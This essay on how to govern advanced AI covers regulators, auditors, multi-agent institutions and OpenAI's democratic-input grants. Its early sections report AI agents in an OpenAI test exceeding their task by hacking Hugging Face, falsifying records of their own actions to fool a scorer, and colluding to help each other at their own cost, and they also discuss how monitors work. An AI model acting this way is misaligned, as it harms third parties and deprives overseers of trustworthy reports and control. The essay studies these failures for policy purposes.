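Human institutions rely heavily on people who report wrongdoing. At Wells Fargo, some employees reported the false accounts. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, although many had recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their task. Some agents declined to take part but did not alert anyone. Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same choice, so a group of 1,200 may contain far less independent judgement than 1,200 employees would.

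Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators. Even so, the tampering sets AI agents apart from aircraft, which do not alter their own flight recorders.

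METR wants deeper inquiries after such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

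Agents that act without instruction are therefore a good reason for the third option, in the form of a permanent investigative body like the one in aviation. Its legal powers would be familiar, but its staff would need to read thousands of agents' records and work out which parts to believe.

### What early testing caught

The Hugging Face breach partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that bad behaviour shows up while the stakes are low. The warning signs appeared in training, about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, in a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. But the people who saw the signs did not get the work stopped, and a later test caused damage, although testing is supposed to prevent it.

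OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how good the monitors are, because OpenAI improved them during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public product's software and instructions. A company's product can therefore be fairly safe even if its internal use of the models is dangerous.

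To find out the worst that a model can do, testers have to remove some of its protections, so the most informative tests are also among the most dangerous. Laboratories that study deadly viruses face the same problem and use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. An AI regulator that looked only at finished products would have missed this incident, so a regulator's authority would have to cover training and testing too.

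### Harm that cannot be undone

Irreversible harm ranges from small losses to mass deaths and, at the extreme, a permanent loss of human control over AI. In one small case, Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace stolen passwords, but it could be less sure of recovering the private test data that some agents had copied into a public dataset.

Smallpox is a useful parallel because governments tightened control of the virus without waiting for a major outbreak to show that they needed to. In 1978, when they had nearly eradicated the disease, a woman in Birmingham died after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. Over the next few years, governments reduced the official stocks to two laboratories, which the World Health Organization inspects. Unlike AI, however, smallpox had little commercial value, and few countries objected to giving it up.

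The 2026 evidence about AI's worst harms consists mostly of forecasts. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. Mother Jones calls such a short timescale an outlier and says most people who worry about extreme risks still expect them in years, not months. METR found no sign of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this finding.

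The Hugging Face breach cannot settle the dispute because people were able to repair most of the damage, and an irreparable catastrophe would settle it too late. Institutions can be designed so that someone has the power to stop an AI system before it causes harm, much as drug regulators require approval before sale. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies the same idea within a private company, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

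Within one country, then, the risk of permanent harm supports the third option, a new body with a familiar power to refuse permission. Between countries, there is a serious argument for the fourth option, a kind of body nobody has tried. Dafoe thinks the greatest risks may ultimately require strong global institutions, and he calls building them "a historically unparalleled challenge". But he thinks this is hard mainly because great powers compete for security, which makes it difficult for them to restrain any technology that might decide a war, not only AI.

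### Systems that help to govern themselves

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can do the research, analysis and writing that governing requires. The railway and the telegraph gave officials new ways to coordinate, but neither could help write the rules for railways and telegraphs. The paper also predicts that AI-designed institutions will probably one day work better than those designed by people.

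The paper draws on administrative law, the rules by which legislatures and courts control expert agencies. A legislature knows less than its agencies and cannot be sure they will keep to their purpose. People who delegate a decision to an AI system are in much the same position.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to set the threshold at which a new model must undergo full safety tests. The paper's approach would work roughly as follows:

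1. People state the aim clearly. In American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. People might refuse to delegate some decisions at all, such as the military use of autonomous AI.
2. The system examines the evidence and proposes a threshold, with its reasons. Courts require agencies to give their actual reasons, not plausible ones invented later.
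3. Members of the public comment, and the system has to take their comments into account and respond to them.
4. An accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal.

The paper also warns that too much interference would waste the expertise that justified delegation. The right amount of interference is not fixed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court decided that judges had been deferring too readily to agencies' readings of their own statutes.

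The comparison is weakest at the second step, because a court can examine an agency's files and question its officials, but an AI system's explanation may not match whatever produced its decision. The paper expresses hope that methods for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually offer a better guarantee than people can give. The Hugging Face records are somewhat encouraging because the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while they worked on falsifying the records of their actions. A future system might disguise its reasoning if it learned that someone was also grading it.

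AI already does some of this work well. Hugging Face used it to detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an openly available model instead. Designing an institution is harder. In METR's exercise in designing evaluations, which is a small version of that task, the models produced nothing the staff could use.

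For now, AI's ability to help with governance supports treating AI safety as a case of general governance design. Existing agencies can use AI tools under rules they already know, as long as a person remains responsible for the decisions.

### Institutions for AI agents

AI agents may also need rules for dealing with one another. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that behave well alone may do harm together. For instance, agents that set competing shops' prices might learn to keep them high without being told to. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

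Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties and how the system records evidence. Monitors would watch the software agents, and rewards and penalties would make obeying the rules each agent's best choice. Economists call this mechanism design, and fines for overfishing follow the same reasoning.

The July breach exposed two difficulties with the proposal, which came out in January 2026. The agents in OpenAI's test assumed that the scorer would check their records for cheating, but they cheated anyway, and the assumption led them to look for ways to alter the records. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information that might help the others. A penalty works on a fishing boat's owner because he cares about his own catch, but it may not work on an agent that will sacrifice its own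 score for the group.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with the breach and proposes seven principles for governing such groups. It draws partly on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities protect shared resources through rules about membership, monitoring, penalties and dispute settlement. Its main example is scientific publishing, where AI agents can produce papers much faster than anyone can review them. Törnberg would have the agents' operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them when they submit papers, so operators whose agents submit more papers would also have to supply more reviews.

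Other principles call for recorded reasons, independent appeals and a separation between judging whether research is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves. Most of them are familiar from the running of courts and universities.

Törnberg also explains where theories about people may fail when applied to AI agents. A fisherman who cheats has to face his neighbours the next day, but an operator can delete an agent that cheats and start a copy under another name. Törnberg would therefore hold the operator responsible. Independent review may also fail, because ten agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake. He recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

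Törnberg treats all seven principles as hypotheses and wants researchers to test them on matched groups of AI agents that differ only in their rules. No government could run such a controlled experiment on its citizens. He has designed a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that follows several of the principles, but he presents it as an illustration, not as proof that they work.

An institution whose members are software agents belongs to the fourth option, since hardly anyone has run one. But its designers have borrowed nearly all its parts from older theories of government, and have had to change them mainly where agents differ from people. Törnberg's experiments could show whether agents keep to the purposes people set for them but, as he acknowledges, not whether those purposes are legitimate. He wants the people who choose the purposes to answer to everyone the agents affect.

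## How governments have answered: existing regulators, new bodies and outside auditors

People were arguing over the four options well before the incidents of 2026. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books". A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. If Khan was right, the first option, leaving existing bodies unchanged, already covers many of the harms AI can cause.

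A month later, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that he wanted a new agency. It would license any effort to build models above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the agency's safety standards.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, a commentary from the same period, accepts Khan's point about the law but objects that legislators wrote those laws for an industrial economy. The FTC's main statute dates from 1914. The commentary also argues that separate decisions by finance, communications and consumer regulators do not amount to a national policy. It proposes a federal agency with well-paid experts, which would assess how serious each risk is, write a code of conduct for it with help from industry specialists, and punish companies that break the code. The agency would also oversee social media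 and search engines, so it would not be a special institution for AI alone.

In 2024 Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, two analysts at Georgetown University, argued instead for using existing agencies in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don’t Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. They said these agencies could start without waiting for a divided Congress, and that many already have the legal power they need. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and on-board appliances, whether or not these contain AI. Corrigan and Daniels conceded that agencies would have to rewrite their procedures for checking software and hire more technical staff, and that some uses of AI probably fall under no agency at all. They also didn't know how far the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling against deference to agencies would weaken regulators, but a new agency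 would have to defend its rules in the same courts.

The two camps had different harms in mind. Corrigan and Daniels meant AI inside something that an agency already regulates, such as an aircraft. Altman meant the model before anyone builds it into a product. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test inside OpenAI, where aviation and banking regulators had no role. A better objection to the FTC's statute than its age is that it mostly lets the agency act after a company has done something wrong. Its age is a weak objection because Congress worded it broadly and in 1938 added a ban on unfair or deceptive practices that covers chatbots as well as patent medicines.

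### Duplicated expertise and capture

Critics of a single AI agency say it would duplicate expertise. It would need radiologists to judge a model that reads X-rays and lending specialists to judge one that approves mortgages, and the government already employs both. Corrigan and Daniels think it is easier to teach these people about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry.

But sector regulators would duplicate expertise too. A hospital, a bank and an airline may all rely on the same model, and if each of their regulators tests it for hidden dangers, each needs its own team of specialists, who are scarce. Governments would need fewer specialists if a single technical office tested the model itself and sector agencies judged how organisations use it.

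Regulatory capture is a more serious objection. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because a government that licenses a trade can keep newcomers out. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways. From 1935 the commission also decided who could enter the interstate trucking business, and for decades it protected established hauliers from competition. An AI licensing agency would oversee a few very rich companies and probably recruit from them. The best-known call for such an agency came from Altman, whose company could expect to get a licence. He said at the hearing that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups, which partly answers the objection, but a successful start-up would eventually need a licence too.

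Supporters of an agency can reply that old agencies with wide remits are also prone to capture, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing showed. The agency's ability to find things out for itself matters more. Stix argues that if a public body has no technical equipment of its own, whoever supplies its information gains power over its decisions. In AI, the suppliers are usually the developers. The Brookings proposal is exposed to this problem because industry experts would help write every code. The agency could reject a draft, but only if its own staff could see what was missing.

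The risk of capture also depends on the agency's powers. Established companies gain more from influencing a body that can keep rivals out of the market by refusing them licences than one that can only inspect and publish. Inspections still favour large companies somewhat, since they can afford them more easily.

### Britain's institute without powers

Britain set up a technical office, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023, before it had any law for that office to apply. AISI is a directorate within a government department. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it tests the most powerful models before release, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping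 point* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

One AI Security Institute study compared openly available models with the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use such figures to estimate how long they have to repair hospital software before anyone can download a model that might attack it.

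However, AISI can't compel developers to do anything, and in November 2026 a House of Commons committee on business and science reported that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards. For example, no one has a statutory right of access to models, companies have no duty to report incidents or near misses, and nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable. Former employees of AI companies told the committee about commercial pressure, and about contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns.

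The committee wants Parliament to create a separate regulator that could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause dangerous training and testing, delay or ban a model's release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce their decision. Ministers, whom voters can remove, would then have authorised the company to accept the risk, at least within Britain.

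Keeping AISI separate also has a practical advantage, because companies may show more to testers who can't punish them. But companies may become more guarded once they know AISI's evidence could lead to a ban, so the committee is right to also want a legal power of access.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that British ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. It would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, still presents independent evaluation as something AISI offers to companies. In the same announcement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

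AISI does have influence. Burnham asked it to publish a letter that day about the growing risks, and quoted its conclusions to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI said in the letter it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Anthropic also announced that day that it was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, which no British official could have ordered it to do.

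Some of the new spending requires no power over developers. The budget allocated £500 million to a package that includes testing advanced AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announces £165 million for biosecurity. Much of this money is for the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Three questions for a new institution

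Stix proposes that anyone setting up an AI institution should decide its purpose, geography and capacity. AISI is a good case for considering these choices because its role is changing.

She describes four roles, each with a different purpose. A coordinator aligns separate efforts, and an analyser gathers evidence and draws conclusions from it. A developer turns such conclusions into policies that a government can adopt. An investigator checks whether companies or governments follow the rules.

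AISI has mostly been an analyser. Burnham now wants it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, which is a policy developer's job. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Stix sees some benefit in combining roles, since people who have studied a subject closely are well placed to write policy on it. But she warns that whoever commissions an analysis can shape the result by choosing the question, and that an analyser who relies on private information depends on the supplier to be honest and thorough. AISI faces both risks, because it sits inside a government department and borrows models from the companies that build them.

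It is not yet an investigator in Stix's sense. She thinks that role makes sense mainly once there are binding rules to check. The designers of an investigator must decide whether it sees only what companies choose to show it or has a legal right to internal documents, and whether it can punish offenders itself. The Commons committee would give the new regulator the power to punish.

Geography is a harder problem for AISI, because most leading developers are American. The clause that Smith describes would formally extend Britain's reach, and there are precedents for inspecting foreign companies. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, inspects foreign factories that export drugs to the United States, and can block a factory's products if it refuses inspection. Britain could make a similar threat, but its market is smaller, and a developer might give up that market instead.

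Burnham is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries, and he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. Stix thinks such groups can save countries from building separate regimes that clash, but that they also spread the founders' approach. Other countries may then join even though that approach suits them badly, because they would otherwise be left out.

Capacity means equipment and people. AISI has plenty of equipment for a public body, but the committee warned that its work also depends on access to talent. Stix would want lawyers and social scientists alongside the engineers. She adds that when several countries set up an institution together, each tends to expect posts for its own nationals, whatever skills the institution needs. If AISI became the core of an international body, hiring might become harder.

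Stix suggests that some institutions need a mandate that outlasts elections, and notes that most government attempts to create a commissioner for future generations soon failed. AISI is a directorate, so ministers can rename, move or shrink it without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security". This flexibility partly addresses Stix's worry about institutions becoming rigid too early, but it also means that a prime minister less interested in AI safety could quietly weaken the institute.

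### The European Commission

The European Commission has much stronger legal powers. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

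The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maker must test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this, and companies can follow it to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The result is fairly close to what the Brookings commentary recommended, except that independent experts led the drafting of the code and an existing institution enforces the rules.

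The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is responsible for this work. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, and their other tasks include promoting AI research and helping national authorities apply the rest of the Act.

The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have had little basis for stopping the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The British committee, which reported after the attack, wants safeguards to apply during development as well.

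The power to recall a model is also limited. It works for models that a company runs on its own computers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded.

Of the four options, Europe chose the second. The Commission has policed cartels for decades by demanding documents, inspecting offices and imposing fines based on turnover. The AI Office deals only with AI, so it could count as a special institution, but its authority comes from the Commission.

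### An accord and a task force in Washington

The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord calls for internal checks, risk assessments and outside reviews, but seems to have no legal force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems do what the designers intended. They also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways.

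"Super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to adopt the term, and AISI's American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair. The Force, a coordinator in Stix's terms, is to deal with AI companies on the government's behalf. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that it will also reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The announcement did not say what authority the Force would have, and nothing published at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

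The Super Intelligence Force's reported charter gives it 120 days to write a report for the president, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One proposal is to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. The report will also cover the possible consequences of overregulation. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force had started work by 16 October and was telling laboratories to report incidents, so its report should be due around mid-February 2027. Until Congress passes a law, a laboratory that ignores the instruction may anger the president but probably won't be fined. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the plan lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

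The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. In line with Khan's position, the prosecutors will mostly apply existing laws. But the department's aims differ from hers, and include protecting American AI technology from foreign misuse and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

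Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and cites how the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the financial industry. But his example supports a stricter conclusion than his own. Banks have to take dialogue with their regulators seriously because those regulators can demand their records and order them to hold more capital.

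In 2004 the SEC also tried a voluntary version, letting the five largest American investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed if they agreed to group-wide supervision. By late September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, another had been forced into a sale, a third had agreed to be sold, and the last two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said it had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". The programme's design was only one of many causes of the financial crisis, but the programme is still the closest precedent in Clayton's own field for supervising powerful companies by consent.

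### Auditors and the states

Some American states have looked to private auditors instead. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. If the growth METR reported in November 2026 continued, the best models would by then be able to finish tasks about fifteen times as long.

At that pace, an audit of a particular model would soon be out of date, but an audit of the company would last longer. Accountants can examine a firm's books once a year, even though it trades every day, because they also check whether its controls would catch errors between audits. An AI auditor could similarly check whether a developer's staff can stop a dangerous test and whether anyone reads the alerts.

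An audit requirement also creates demand for auditors before anyone has decided who is fit to be one. California legislators have considered two bills to address this.

An early version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by the certified model. This would give companies a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

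Credit-rating agencies had similar incentives before 2008. American regulators gave their ratings official weight, while the banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agency. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. A state that approves private certifiers therefore has to watch them closely and be willing to remove them, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

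AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain AI audits, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A register makes it possible to exclude dishonest auditors but doesn't specify what auditors should test, so it provides only part of the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want.

The federal government may also oppose state laws. The Justice Department's new task force takes over the work of a unit created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges succeed, the United States could lose its binding audit requirements and be left with the accord's voluntary ones.

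### How much of this is new

The table below sets these arrangements against the four options and gives an older institution that each resembles.

| Arrangement | Option | Older form | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | New body of a familiar kind | Government laboratory | None |
| Regulator proposed by the Commons committee | New body of a familiar kind | Workplace safety inspectorate | Could stop training or release |
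| European Commission and its AI Office | Existing body with new powers and staff | EU competition enforcement | Inspection, fines, recall |
| White House accord | No new body | Industry code of conduct | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | New body of a familiar kind | Presidential task force | None stated |
| Illinois SB 315 | No new public body | Annual financial audit | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813, early form | New bodies of a familiar kind | State-approved private certifiers | Only over developers that seek certification |
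| California AB 1405 | Existing body with new powers | Register of a licensed profession | None directly; it covers auditors |

Nothing in the table belongs to the fourth option. Even the committee's most drastic proposal, a power to halt a company's training run, has a British precedent. Since 1974 health and safety inspectors have been able to stop any work they believe risks serious injury, without waiting for an accident or asking a court. But inspectors can see unsafe scaffolding, and they would have to judge a training run from tests that the experts themselves distrust.

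AISI is perhaps the most unusual of the existing bodies. Government laboratories have long tested commercial products, but they can usually buy them in a shop. AISI tests unreleased models that belong to foreign companies, with the companies' permission. The committee's proposals would make AISI more conventional by adding a regulator with legal powers to work alongside it.

This pattern gives some support to the view that AI safety is a matter of general governance design. The support is weaker than it looks because, as Stix notes, governments often fall back on existing institutions and laws when something unexpected happens, since that can be quicker than developing new ones. Most of these measures are also too recent to judge. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, the Illinois audits haven't begun, and the British regulator doesn't exist.

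## OpenAI's grants for democratic input

Regulators and auditors can hold an AI company to the law, but the law leaves open much of what a model should do, such as whether it should comfort a grieving user, how it should describe a controversial politician, or whether it should draw "a CEO" as a man or a woman. Unless somebody else has a say, the company's staff decide these questions for everyone who uses the model.

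In May 2023 OpenAI offered grants for better ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Its launch announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), argues that no single person, company or country should dictate these decisions. The grants addressed legitimacy, the question of who has the right to decide, but did little about the other problems that recur in AI governance. For example, a representative group of citizens could write excellent rules for how AI systems give emotional support without learning anything about a company's hidden test results.

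### The terms

OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000. Teams had a month to apply. The winners had about three months to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people, and publish their findings and code. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchange opinions, deliberate, and decide on an outcome by a transparent method.

The results were not binding, "at least for now". OpenAI also said that the answers mattered less than improving the methods, and that the programme was meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. It is reasonable not to bind a company to the results of an untested prototype, but under these terms a project could succeed completely without changing how any model behaved.

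OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour, partly because it could test the resulting rules by comparing two versions of a model. It suggested eight questions, such as how far a chatbot should adapt to a user's tastes and when it should give medical, financial or legal advice. None of the eight was about when to release a model or how to test one safely. A citizens' panel that kept to the list would have had no reason to discuss the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

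OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams whose members came from 12 countries.

### The ten projects

| Project | What the team worked on |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | A collection of example requests, with judgments on how a model should answer |
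| Collective Dialogues | Written rules that different parts of the public support |
| Deliberation at Scale | A web app that matches people for discussions assisted by AI |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot that asks people about their values and maps how those values relate |
| Energize AI | Rules with strong support across polarised groups |
| Generative Social Choice | A short list of statements that represents the range of opinion |
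| Inclusive.AI | Voting methods that record how strongly people feel |
| Rappler | Linked online and in-person discussions in the Philippines |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African artists when AI developers use their work |
| Recursive Public | Connected online consultations in Taiwan and abroad |

Some of these teams worked on which situations a rule should cover, some on who takes part, and others on how to combine people's views. The Case Law team concentrated on situations. In a talk recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), Kevin Feng, a member of the team, discussed the rule that a model should "consider both sides" of political issues. The rule fails in his example of a Canadian who asks how the Green Party's policy on carbon emissions compares with those of the New Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives, because there are four sides. Feng's team wanted experts and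 members of the public to judge many such cases, so that rule writers could find these gaps in advance and a model could look up the closest precedent.

### Rules that every group can accept

The Collective Dialogues team drew on two older practices. In peace negotiations, mediators look for points on which hostile parties already agree. In citizens' assemblies, a cross-section of the public studies an issue before giving its view. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, note that an assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their process took about two weeks, and recruiting the participants cost around $10,000. It has five steps:

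1. Between 250 and 300 people learn about an issue online, write down their views and vote on one another's answers.
2. Software picks out the answers with the most support across groups, and a language model, GPT-4, turns them into 30 to 40 draft rules. The organisers keep 7 to 15.
3. Experts suggest improvements.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 people comments on the rules, and the organisers revise them again.
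5. Another 1,000 people vote on each rule and on the whole policy.

Nobody could read every answer in the first step, so each person votes on a small sample and a statistical model estimates the missing votes.

The second step depends on cross-group agreement, which ranks statements by their support in each group instead of their average support. Konya and colleagues give each statement a score equal to its support in the group that likes it least:

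b = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees with the statement, a₂ the share of the second, and so on. In an invented example, 60 people belong to one group and 40 to another.

| | First group (60 people) | Second group (40 people) | Total in favour | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% (54 people) | 30% (12 people) | 66 | 30% |
| Statement B | 65% (39 people) | 60% (24 people) | 63 | 60% |

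Statement A would win an ordinary vote by 66 to 63, but Statement B wins on cross-group agreement because a majority of each group supports it.

A draft rule also has to follow from what people wrote. GPT-4 finds the answer that best supports each rule and estimates the strength of that support from 0 to 1. The software multiplies this estimate by the answer's cross-group score to get the rule's score. In one example, the answer supporting a rule about linking to reputable medical sources had a cross-group score of 0.6. GPT-4 estimated the support at 0.8, so the rule scored 0.48.

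Konya and colleagues ran the process three times with samples chosen to match the US population, for a total of about 4,700 people.

| Policy for AI assistants | Overall support | Lowest support in any group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | 85% | 77% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | 87% | 72% |

The team chose vaccines to test whether the process could handle a politically divisive subject. At a demonstration day in September 2023, described in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), it had admitted that its early success might mean only that the first subject was not very contentious. The vaccine result is encouraging, but many of the rules are easy for both sides to accept. One of the most popular, with 94 per cent support, requires the model always to suggest consulting a medical professional.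 Only 64 per cent supported a rule requiring the model to present a range of evidence, without claiming a definite answer, when doctors disagree. Even that rule leaves open who decides whether doctors disagree, which is often what people are arguing about.

Experts and the public also wanted somewhat different things. Doctors suggested ranking medical sources, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. That rule got 64 per cent support, the second lowest of the 11 rules in the medical policy. A process that kept only the most popular rules might have dropped it.

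Cross-group agreement depends on which groups the organisers count. Konya and colleagues used age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. On medical advice, support was 11 points higher among people with a college education than among those with no more than a high school education, and ten points higher among men than among women. Democrats and Republicans differed by only four points, so a study that compared only parties would have missed the largest gaps. The score also doesn't reveal a minority that is spread evenly across the groups. If a quarter of every group rejects a rule, the rule scores 75 per cent, however strongly those people object. The Collective Dialogues team met such a minority in each session, a few people who felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions.

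Organisers can instead let software sort people into groups by how they vote. Civic AI's *Polis Deliberation Mirror* shows this approach in a consultation of 62 people in March 2026. The consultation's top statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94 per cent support overall and 88 per cent in the least supportive of the three groups. Grouping people by their votes makes a minority that votes alike easier to see, but the groups depend on which statements people voted on.

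Konya and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The organisers make many decisions that could bias the outcome, and the process suits only issues that people can learn about quickly. It is also designed to find consensus, so it doesn't directly resolve cases where people disagree and somebody still has to decide.

### A statement for each fifth of the public

The Generative Social Choice team wanted to show the range of opinion, not only the common ground. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its usual methods need a fixed list of options, such as the candidates in an election. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write new options from what people had said.

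The aim was proportional representation of opinions. If five statements are to represent 100 people, each should stand for 20, and a group of 20 with a shared view is entitled to one. Suppose that 60 people care most about privacy, 20 about accuracy, and 20 about having as few restrictions as possible, and that each person approves only of statements about their own concern. If the five most popular statements won, all five could be about privacy, since each of those would get 60 votes. Under proportional representation, the privacy group would get three statements and the other groups one each.

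The process builds the list one statement at a time:

1. It looks for the statement that some group of 20 people would like most, judging each group by its least satisfied member.
2. It adds that statement to the list and sets aside the 20 people who like it best.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Fish and colleagues proved that the result meets a standard called balanced justified representation. To check a list, one assigns 20 people to each statement. The list fails if there is a group of at least 20 people who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. An older standard, without the balance requirement, would accept one statement for the 60 people who care about privacy and two for each of the smaller groups, because everyone would have at least one statement to approve of.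 That would give 40 people four-fifths of the list.

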